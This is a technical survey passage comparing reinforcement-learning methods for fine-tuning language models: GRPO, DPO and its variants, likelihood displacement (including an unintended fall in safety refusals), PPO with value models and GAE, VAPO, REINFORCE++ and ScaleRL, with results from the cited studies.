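Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that if GRPO works by contrast, it should not need large groups to estimate the mean and standard deviation precisely. They report that GRPO performed about as well with two responses per prompt as with sixteen, while generating an eighth as many responses and cutting training time by over 70%. Cheng and colleagues found large gains from bigger groups, but they trained for much longer and measured the best result at a given compute budget, so two responses may be enough for a short run but too few for a long one.

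### When DPO and reward maximization share an optimum

DPO and KL-penalized reward maximization end at the same policy under these conditions:

1. Both use the same pairs, the same reference model and the same β.
2. The policy can represent π*, and the reward model can represent the matching reward.
3. The pairs cover every response that the reference model can produce, and a chain of comparisons links all responses to the same prompt.
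4. There are enough labels to estimate each preference probability, and both training procedures reach their optimum.

The reward model and DPO's implicit reward then minimize the same loss, so they differ only by a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written as β · log(π/π_ref) plus such a constant. DPO therefore loses no generality by skipping the reward model, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

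The two methods can agree even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but their shared optimum maximizes the reward behind those choices only if they do. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often, the fitted scores are equal and the policy stays at the reference. If it contains no comparisons of C with A, the fit puts A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, so the optimum depends on which pairs are in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for any preference probabilities and any sampling scheme that covers all responses, but that in general this optimum has no explicit formula.

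### Few labels and missing responses

Real datasets break the third and fourth conditions. Most pairs have a single label, and a pair whose labels all agree has no finite optimum, since −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows. Training keeps lowering the odds of the dispreferred response, however large β is. Lambert says that β fixes DPO's distance from the reference model in advance, which is true only when the labels disagree enough for an optimum to exist. Otherwise the distance also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The scores of a reward model fitted to the same labels can also drift apart without limit, but they are finite once its training stops, and the KL penalty then sets a definite limit on the policy.

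Responses missing from the dataset cause a different failure. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset compares only A with B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B. The policies (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.03, 0.06, 0.91) therefore have the same loss, although the second produces C, which nobody has rated, 91% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.21 and 1.82. A method that samples from the policy would generate C, score it and apply the KL penalty. The score could be wrong, since the reward model wasn't trained on comparisons with C either, but the penalty would still apply.

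Rafailov and colleagues recommend generating the preference pairs with the model that serves as π_ref. If an unknown model generated the pairs, they first fit π_ref to the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between π_ref and that model.

With limited data, it can also matter whether the reward or the policy is easier to learn. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes theoretical work by Shi and colleagues in which learning a reward first requires fewer comparisons if the reward is simpler than the policy it implies. For instance, a preference for polite replies may depend on a few features of the finished text, whereas the best policy must specify how every token changes the chance of ending up polite. Fitting the policy directly can be better if the reward model has the wrong form. Zhang and colleagues caution that the strongest of these results rest on stylized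 constructions.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses grows, and the gap can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the two log-likelihoods go from −20 and −22 to −30 and −45. The gap grows from 2 to 15, so the loss falls, but the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to produce the preferred response.

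*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It distinguishes benign cases, where the probability shifts to responses as good as the preferred one, from catastrophic cases, where it shifts to much worse ones.

Displacement is possible because responses share parameters. If each response had its own logit, training on the contrast s_w − s_l would raise the preferred response's logit, lower the other's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the preferred response would always gain probability. In a real model, the output layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector and an internal vector that the model computes from the text so far. Training on a pair moves the internal vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors, which changes the logits of all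 other tokens too.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the tokens "Never", "No" and "Yes" have values of −2, −1 and +1, where higher values mean more agreement. To prefer "No" over "Never", training moves the internal value in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is toward agreement. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. Starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 then become 0.02, 0.51 and 0.47. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most.

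Razin and colleagues observed this in language models trained with DPO on a single prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
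| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Forms of "yes" |

Earlier explanations attributed the displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. But it also occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, where most of those causes are absent. The displacement changed the meaning most when the two tokens were similar in meaning, because the difference between their vectors then reflects little of what they share.

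For longer responses, the theory also involves the internal vectors at each position. From it Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the internal vectors over the positions of the preferred and dispreferred response. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, without exception. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more probable. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

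The most serious example concerned safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate a pair of responses per unsafe prompt. A judge model preferred refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The pairs were the models' own samples, so generating the dataset with the starting model does not prevent the problem.

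Reward weighting with fresh samples offers some protection against this. Two refusals would usually get nearly equal rewards, so training would put almost no weight on the difference between them. If training still made compliant answers more probable, the policy would begin to generate them, and their low rewards would make them less probable again. DPO on a fixed dataset gives the pair of refusals full weight and never generates the compliant answer.

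Several remedies exist:

- **Filtering the pairs:** Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. The refusal rate then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but larger shares brought the problem back.
- **Adding a supervised term:** Adding the log-likelihood of the preferred response to the objective also prevented the fall in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.
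- **Using more distinct pairs:** DPO on responses from a varied set of models, with human labels, caused no displacement.
- **Changing the loss:** Lambert mentions Cal-DPO, which adjusts the optimization, and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the implicit reward.

How much displacement matters outside such cases is less clear. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses both fell sharply, on test data as well as training data. It links this to how datasets such as UltraFeedback are made, with several models answering each prompt and GPT-4 choosing between the answers. Yet DPO has improved many models' general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting. Their experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the refusal experiment trained only on unsafe prompts.

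### Methods between DPO and reward weighting

Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the DPO loss but generates the pairs during training. The current policy writes two responses, a judge (a language model or reward model) picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step. This update differs from two-sample RLOO only in how it weights each pair. The optimum depends on how the judge chooses. If it chooses response 1 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), the average update is zero at π*. If it always chooses the response with the higher reward, the updates continue in the same direction, and the policy drifts toward always giving the highest-reward response.

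Identity preference optimization (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, provides the finite optimum that DPO lacks when labels always favor the same response. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, which Gaikwad writes as (Δ − 1)², so updates reduce the margin Δ once it exceeds 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one therefore stop growing at about 22,000 times their value under the reference model. IPO does not prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the margin, and Razin and colleagues found similar falls in the preferred response's probability under IPO.

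Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single responses labeled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs up or down, and needs no pairs. It compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point, which serves as a baseline and which KTO estimates from the policy's average divergence from the reference model. Training pushes good responses above that point and bad ones below it, and developers can weight the two kinds differently. A response's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)), where d is its distance from the reference point. This product is 0.25 at zero and 0.10 at a distance of 2 on either side. KTO therefore gives little weight to responses the policy gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs the policy gets badly wrong. KTO's weighting limits the effect of mistaken labels but slows learning when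 the labels are right.

Another group of methods puts the reward gap back. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains a reward model and then fits the policy's margin to the difference between the two scores:

loss = (r₁ − r₂ − Δ)²

Here Δ is again the margin of response 1 over response 2. Training looks almost the same as in DPO, except that each pair comes with a target number. REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, repeats this kind of regression in rounds, with the latest policy in place of the reference model. Yao and colleagues used a loss of this form to derive the group-mean update.

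The table compares the weights these losses put on the contrast s_w − s_l, with β = 0.1. The two numerical columns apply at the start of training.

| Method | Weight | Rewards 0.9 and 0.8 | Rewards 0.9 and 0.1 | Weight is zero when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, two samples | (r_w − r_l)/2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | The rewards tie |
| GRPO, two samples | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The rewards tie |
| DPO | β · σ(−Δ) | 0.05 | 0.05 | Never |
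| IPO | 2β · (1 − Δ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | Δ = 1 |
| Reward-difference regression | 2β · (r_w − r_l − Δ) | 0.02 | 0.16 | Δ = r_w − r_l |

The ratio between the two pairs and the stopping point matter more than the overall size of a weight.

Adding a KL penalty to RLOO's reward changes its weight to (r_w − r_l − Δ)/2. This is the regression weight divided by 4β, so the two methods move the policy in the same direction on any pair throughout training. The regression loss is well defined on a fixed dataset, and it reaches its minimum at π* if the data cover all responses. Two-sample RLOO with the penalty in the reward therefore works on old pairs without importance ratios, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' result about the best policy.

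*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this connection. They show that it includes both IPO and the ordinary policy gradient as special cases, and that it can train on off-policy data if the baseline is right. They tested it on a toy problem and on summarization, where they treated a learned reward model as the ground truth. The summarization test can therefore show whether the method optimizes a given score, but not whether people would prefer the summaries.

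Regression also handles near-ties better. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that DPO and other methods based on the Bradley-Terry model have trouble with pairs when labelers were unsure or the responses were almost equally good. A single label records a near-tie as a win, and DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses. The paper's method, DRDO, trains the policy to match a reward model's scores and rank the pairs in the same step, without a reference model. The paper reports better results than common preference methods, including on pairs with small reward differences. All these regression methods depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, so they bring back the calibration problems that preference labels avoid.

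### Choosing pairs and using more than two responses

Generating a response costs much less than paying a person to compare two. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore ask which pairs to label when the number of labels is fixed. Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the usual practice is to label one pair or all pairs from a small set of responses. Their method generates a larger pool of responses from the reference model and selects the most informative pairs across all prompts to label.

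The selection uses the gradient of Δ, which measures how strongly each pair's margin responds to the parameters. Two nearly identical responses have nearly equal log-likelihood gradients, so their margin barely responds and labeling them provides little information. A set of pairs is most useful if its gradients cover the parameter directions that affect the final policy's penalized reward. Han and colleagues summarize this coverage in one matrix and use it to prove upper and lower bounds on how far DPO ends up from the optimum. In experiments on film reviews and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the selected pairs gave better policies than the same number of pairs chosen by common selection rules.

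The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the optimum. The theory and the CHES score both give a reason against using pairs of very similar responses. The theory's reason concerns the information in a label, while the CHES score's concerns the side effects of training on it.

If a reward model is available, there is no need to reduce a group of responses to pairs at all. DDO-RM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on a whole distribution over the candidates. It works as follows:

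1. Compute the policy's average log-probability per token for each candidate, and turn these scores into probabilities p that add up to one over the candidates.
2. Score each candidate with the reward model.
3. Form a target q by multiplying each p by an exponential factor in the reward and rescaling.
4. Train the policy so that its p moves toward q.

With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and a factor of exp(r), the target q is (0.433, 0.096, 0.471), the same distribution that the earlier full fit with exponential weights reached. The step toward q raises C and lowers A and B, so low-scoring candidates also contribute to the update. Matching q does not mean that the model would generate the responses in those proportions, because p is computed from per-token averages and covers only the listed candidates.

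The evidence for DDO-RM is thin so far. Zhang and colleagues compared it with DPO on Pythia-410M, a very small model, using three random seeds. The model trained with DDO-RM ranked the preferred response higher in 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for random guessing. Each prompt had only two candidates, so the experiment did not test the advantage of a larger set. Unlike DPO, DDO-RM also had a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues name PPO with the same reward model as the fairer comparison.

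## What full RLHF with PPO adds

PPO keeps the reward model and fresh samples, which DPO doesn't use. A plain reward-weighted update gives every token in a response the same weight, whereas PPO trains a value model to predict rewards from partial responses and uses the predictions to give each token its own advantage. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch and clips the importance ratio to limit how far the policy moves.

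### The value model

The value model V takes the state s_t, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and predicts the reward the finished response will receive. It is trained alongside the policy to minimize ½(V(s_t) − R_t)², where R_t is a target based on the actual reward.

Besides supplying a baseline, the value model can separate good steps from bad ones within a response. The main drawback is memory use, because PPO trains both the policy and the value model, and may also keep the frozen reward and reference models in memory. A common setup with the Adam optimizer stores about 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 bytes for each frozen one. Four models of 7 billion parameters each then need about 252 GB, not counting working memory, and the value model accounts for 112 GB of that.

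A reward-weighted update does not need a value model if it can get its baseline from another source, such as the other responses in a group. But a group baseline does not indicate which part of a response went wrong.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, turns the value model's predictions into advantages. It starts from the change in predicted reward at each token:

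δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward that arrives at token t, which is zero before the end of the response if we ignore the KL penalty. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero. The advantage of token t adds up this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the remaining reward minus V(s_t), so the value model serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, the advantage is δ_t alone, so it depends on the value model's prediction for the next state.

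Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. It has a 40% chance of success at the start and 60% after a sound first step, then makes a mistake that cuts the chance to 10%, and finally gives a wrong answer with a reward of 0. If the value model predicts these chances correctly, the advantages are:

| Step | Predicted reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound first step | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
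| Mistake | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 → end | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0, the update reinforces the sound step even though the response failed. With λ = 1, it suppresses that step along with the mistake, and only other samples can correct this. A λ below 1 therefore reduces variance, but it adds bias when the value model is inaccurate. For example, if the value model wrongly predicts 0.3 after the sound step, λ = 0 gives that step an advantage of −0.1 however many samples are drawn.

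The final reward enters a token's advantage with a weight of λ raised to the number of tokens after that token. At the usual λ of 0.95, the weight is 0.44 for a token 16 places from the end and 0.006 for one 100 places from the end. In a long response, the advantages of nearly all tokens therefore depend mainly on the value model's predictions rather than on the reward.

### Tokens as actions and the clipped ratio

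PPO treats each token as an action so that the value model can evaluate each one. Without a value model, and with a reward only at the end of the response, treating the whole response as one action would give the same update, except that PPO computes the importance ratio separately for each token.

With ρ for a token's importance ratio, PPO maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip limits ρ to the given range and ε is usually 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, updates on it stop once its probability exceeds 0.12. With a negative advantage, they stop below 0.08. The minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. If a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, PPO still raises it.

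Clipping takes little compute, but tokens outside the range contribute nothing to the gradient. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the update is A · ∇ log π. A method that takes one step per fresh batch can therefore drop both the ratio and the clipping, as long as the generating and training software assign the same probabilities to each token.

### "Back to Basics"

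In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a language model needs the parts that PPO adds. They expected it would not, because high variance in the gradient estimates is less of a concern when the model is already pretrained. Their study did much to revive REINFORCE for language models.

The experiments used two public datasets. TL;DR has about 93,000 preference pairs of Reddit post summaries, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) has about 112,000 pairs of dialogues. The team trained Pythia-6.9B on both and Llama-7B on HH. For each model and dataset, all the methods that needed a reward model used the same one.

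To test GAE, the team trained Llama with PPO on HH at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell with each reduction in λ. Removing the clipping did not hurt training, and removing the ratio as well, with λ = 1, if anything helped slightly. Across all models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average.

The clipping result depends on the team's limited reuse of data. Every method took two gradient steps per batch, and clipping can't affect the first because all ratios are 1 at that point. The λ result also partly reflects the quality of the value model. If the model's predictions were accurate, a lower λ would add little bias, so the steady fall suggests that they were poor.

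The table repeats the GPT-4 win rates (in percent) from the earlier comparison of baselines and adds those of the other methods. "Vanilla policy gradient" keeps per-token advantages and a learned baseline but sets λ to 1 and drops the ratio and clipping. REINFORCE is the version with the moving-average baseline.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
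| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO's win rate by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but it generated four times as many responses per prompt. REINFORCE is the fairer comparison, and it beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. The vanilla policy gradient already had most of that lead, beating PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 3.2 to 20.3, which does not match its table.) Replacing the per-token advantages and learned baseline with a moving average added only 0.3 to 3.0 points. REINFORCE therefore did at least as well as PPO with one fewer model in memory.

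RLOO's advantage over RAFT, which trains only on the best response in each group, is less certain. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gaps of 1.6 and 0.8 on HH with four samples could be due to chance. RLOO did better in other tests. With random noise added to the rewards, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's, because noise can easily change which response ranks first. With a stronger KL penalty, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model.

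### How far the result reaches

PPO seems to have worked poorly as a baseline on dialogue. Its Llama responses on HH averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. A 16-token reply is about one sentence, which will seldom seem more helpful than the full reply that a person preferred. The 32-point gap is therefore probably due more to this PPO run than to PPO in general. On TL;DR, where good answers are short anyway, PPO came within 3.1 points of REINFORCE.

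Ahmadian and colleagues also tuned the methods slightly unequally, trying three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO and the vanilla policy gradient. This probably made no difference, because they ended up using the same rate, 10⁻⁶, for every method.

The study also does not show how the methods compare on long texts or how people would judge their outputs, because supervised and reward-model training limited the context to 512 tokens and no human graders checked GPT-4's judgements. The team did not examine over-optimization of the reward model, which could be worse for a method that maximizes the reward more effectively. The GPT-4 win rates give some reassurance because they did not come from the reward model.

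### Why plain PPO fails on long reasoning

Because noise grows with length, a value model can help more on reasoning traces of thousands of tokens, but it is also harder to train on them. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied standard PPO to Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

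Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced the failure to two errors in the value model. One comes from the usual practice of starting the value model from the reward model, which learned to score only finished responses and tends to give incomplete text a low score. The value model's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, regardless of its quality, and GAE counts every rise as a positive δ. Early tokens have the most rises ahead of them, so they get the largest undeserved advantages. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss of length to this bias. It may also have shortened PPO's replies in the 2024 dialogue experiments, but that is a guess.

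The other error comes from using λ = 0.95 in the value model's own training targets. The final reward then has little effect on the targets for early tokens, so the model mostly learns to reproduce its own later predictions.

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining:** before the policy changes, the value model trains on responses from the fixed starting policy, with the actual final reward as its target.
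- **Separate λ values:** the value model's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ.

With a context of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% on AIME 2024 and VC-PPO 48.8%. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO did not extend to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%. On Codeforces programming problems, GRPO scored 12.6% and VC-PPO 12.8%.

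The most informative test varied the policy's λ while the value model's stayed at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

At λ = 1, where the value model acts only as a baseline, VC-PPO scored lower than GRPO's 35.8. It overtook GRPO only when the value model's predictions also determined which tokens got the credit. In this experiment, the benefit of a value model came from evaluating parts of a response, which a group baseline can't do.

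This contradicts the finding in "Back to Basics" that λ = 1 works best. Two differences may explain why. The responses here were far longer, so there was more noise to remove, and the value model had been pretrained, so a lower λ added less bias. Neither study varied length and value-model quality separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

Using an arbitrary value function in GAE leaves the policy gradient unbiased only when λ = 1, although Yuan and colleagues also claim this without that condition. Their derivation removes V(s_t), which is a valid baseline, but when λ is below 1 the advantage still contains value predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions bias the update. The collapse of plain PPO in their experiments is an example of this bias.

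### VAPO against group baselines

A month later, a larger ByteDance team that included Yuan and Yue extended the method in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model without supervised fine-tuning and reported an average of 60.4% on AIME 2024, with three runs all peaking between 60 and 61%. The best earlier result from a method without a value model was DAPO's 50%, which VAPO matched in 60% of DAPO's training steps. However, the comparison of steps doesn't include the extra computation for the value model.

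VAPO adjusts λ to the length l of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The sum of GAE's weights, 1/(1 − λ), is always 5% of the response length, so each token's advantage covers roughly that share of the response after it. The final reward's direct weight on the first token is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The advantages of early tokens therefore depend on the value model even more than a λ of 0.998 suggests, which helps explain why the value model's pretraining matters so much.

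The team removed VAPO's additions one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| DAPO, no value model | 50 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without a supervised loss on correct answers | 54 |
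| VAPO without groups of responses | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing any one of VAPO's three changes to the value model or GAE lowered its score below that of DAPO, which has no value model. A badly configured value model can therefore be worse than none.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO partly reflects a supervised loss that imitates VAPO's own correct answers. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54%, only four points above DAPO. VAPO also gained five points from sampling 16 responses for each of 512 prompts instead of one response for each of 8,192. Replacing the value model with a group baseline while keeping the rest of VAPO would isolate the value model's effect, but that experiment is missing.

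Other evidence is less favourable to value models. Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which earlier used PPO with a value model and λ = 1, only matched GRPO and DAPO. This fits the λ results from VC-PPO, where a value model used only as a baseline brought no advantage. In the POISE tests described earlier, PPO's value model also scored slightly lower than a simple regression on the policy's activations.

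### Critic-free methods on tool use

Methods without a value model are often called critic-free, because "critic" is the older name for a value model. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's clipped objective but sets λ to 1 and replaces the value model with batch statistics. The basic version normalizes each advantage by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. A second version subtracts each group's mean reward before this normalization.

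When Qwen2.5-7B could run Python code to solve mathematics problems, the second version averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. About half of its lead over PPO came from AIME 2025, where it scored 27.2% and PPO scored 21.7%. On AIME 2024, it scored 30.8% and PPO scored 30.2%. This is good evidence that a value model is unnecessary for competitive results on such tasks, but without error bars it is weak evidence that leaving one out improves them. The comparison did not include VC-PPO or VAPO.

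The basic version needed only one response per prompt for general chat. Hu and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B, with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 preference pairs, and reported a score of 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult user requests. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, each with four responses per prompt.

### What critic-free recipes keep from PPO

Most recipes for reasoning that drop the value model still constrain the importance ratio in some way. Decugis and colleagues compared reward weights within PPO's clipping framework, and Lambert notes that RLOO's advantages can also be combined with PPO's clipping.

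| Method | Value model | λ for the policy | Control on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Usually 0.95 | Clipping |
| VAPO | Yes | Depends on length | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
| GRPO | No | 1 | Clipping |
| REINFORCE++ | No | 1 | Clipping |
| ScaleRL | No | 1 | Truncation |
| RLOO in "Back to Basics" | No | 1 | None |

Critic-free methods have no value predictions to mix in, so their λ of 1 means only that every token gets the full final reward.

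Recipes such as ScaleRL keep the ratio because large systems often train on stale samples. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) presented ScaleRL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their training software could run up to eight updates ahead of the software that generated responses. After eight updates, the policy has moved much further than it does in the two steps per batch of "Back to Basics".

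Many recipes have changed how PPO clips the probability ratio. DAPO introduced separate lower and upper limits, and VAPO sets them to 0.8 and 1.28. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its updates stop, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit. Raising the upper limit gives rare tokens more room and helps keep the output varied. VAPO keeps the lower limit close to 1 because a looser one would let updates push rare tokens toward zero.

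ScaleRL uses a loss called CISPO, which truncates the ratio instead:

weight on a token = min(ρ, cap) · A

CISPO multiplies the ordinary log-likelihood gradient by the truncated ratio, which it treats as a constant when differentiating. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has reached a ratio of 1.5. PPO with ε = 0.2 gives that token no gradient, while CISPO continues to raise its probability with a capped weight. CISPO is therefore a reward-weighted update with a limited off-policy correction, and is closer to REINFORCE than to PPO.

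To compare such choices, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's success rate on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A now stands for the level the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the curve has made half its total gain, and a larger B means a steeper rise. When the team changed only the loss in an early recipe, CISPO and GSPO (which uses one ratio for the whole response) both reached a clearly higher A than DAPO's clipped loss. In the finished recipe, switching back to DAPO's loss left A about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Khatri and colleagues still prefer CISPO because it is less sensitive to the exact limit on the ratio.

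Training-inference mismatch distorts the ratios too. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduces the mismatch, and in the early recipe it raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain is well above the error in A, which is about 0.02 based on three repeated runs of ScaleRL. In the finished recipe, the higher precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

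The main experiments did not include a value model, so they leave open whether one would have raised A further. But they show that training without one can remain stable at large scale. One ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the rest.

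## When to choose reward weighting, DPO or PPO

Reward weighting, DPO and PPO can all start from the same human comparisons, and under ideal conditions they lead to the same policy. In practice, the choice depends on what form the feedback takes, whether the model can generate and score new responses during training, how long those responses are, how reliable the reward is, and how much memory and engineering time are available.

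### Scores or only comparisons

Labelling the higher-scoring of two responses to a prompt as preferred turns scores into preference pairs. With right-or-wrong rewards, this loses little information because every usable pair has the same reward gap. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, built DPO pairs for mathematics by picking one correct and one incorrect response at random. They skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect; GRPO learns nothing from those prompts either. With graded scores, the gap varies between pairs, and the preference label doesn't record its size. This favours reward weighting if the gap sizes are meaningful, and DPO if they are mostly noise.

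Turning comparisons into scores requires a reward model, which can then score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on prompts from the GSM8K training set. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 46% to 62%. But a 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to UltraFeedback gave worse results on mathematics prompts from elsewhere than on UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because it generalized poorly. Extra prompts are therefore useful only if the reward model can score the answers accurately.

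### PPO against DPO on the same comparisons

The best-known comparisons of PPO and DPO date from 2024 and used models that are now old, so the mechanisms they identify are more informative than the exact margins. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table gives average scores over six skill categories, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

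| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Replacing StackExchange with UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 4.3 points, so the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method.

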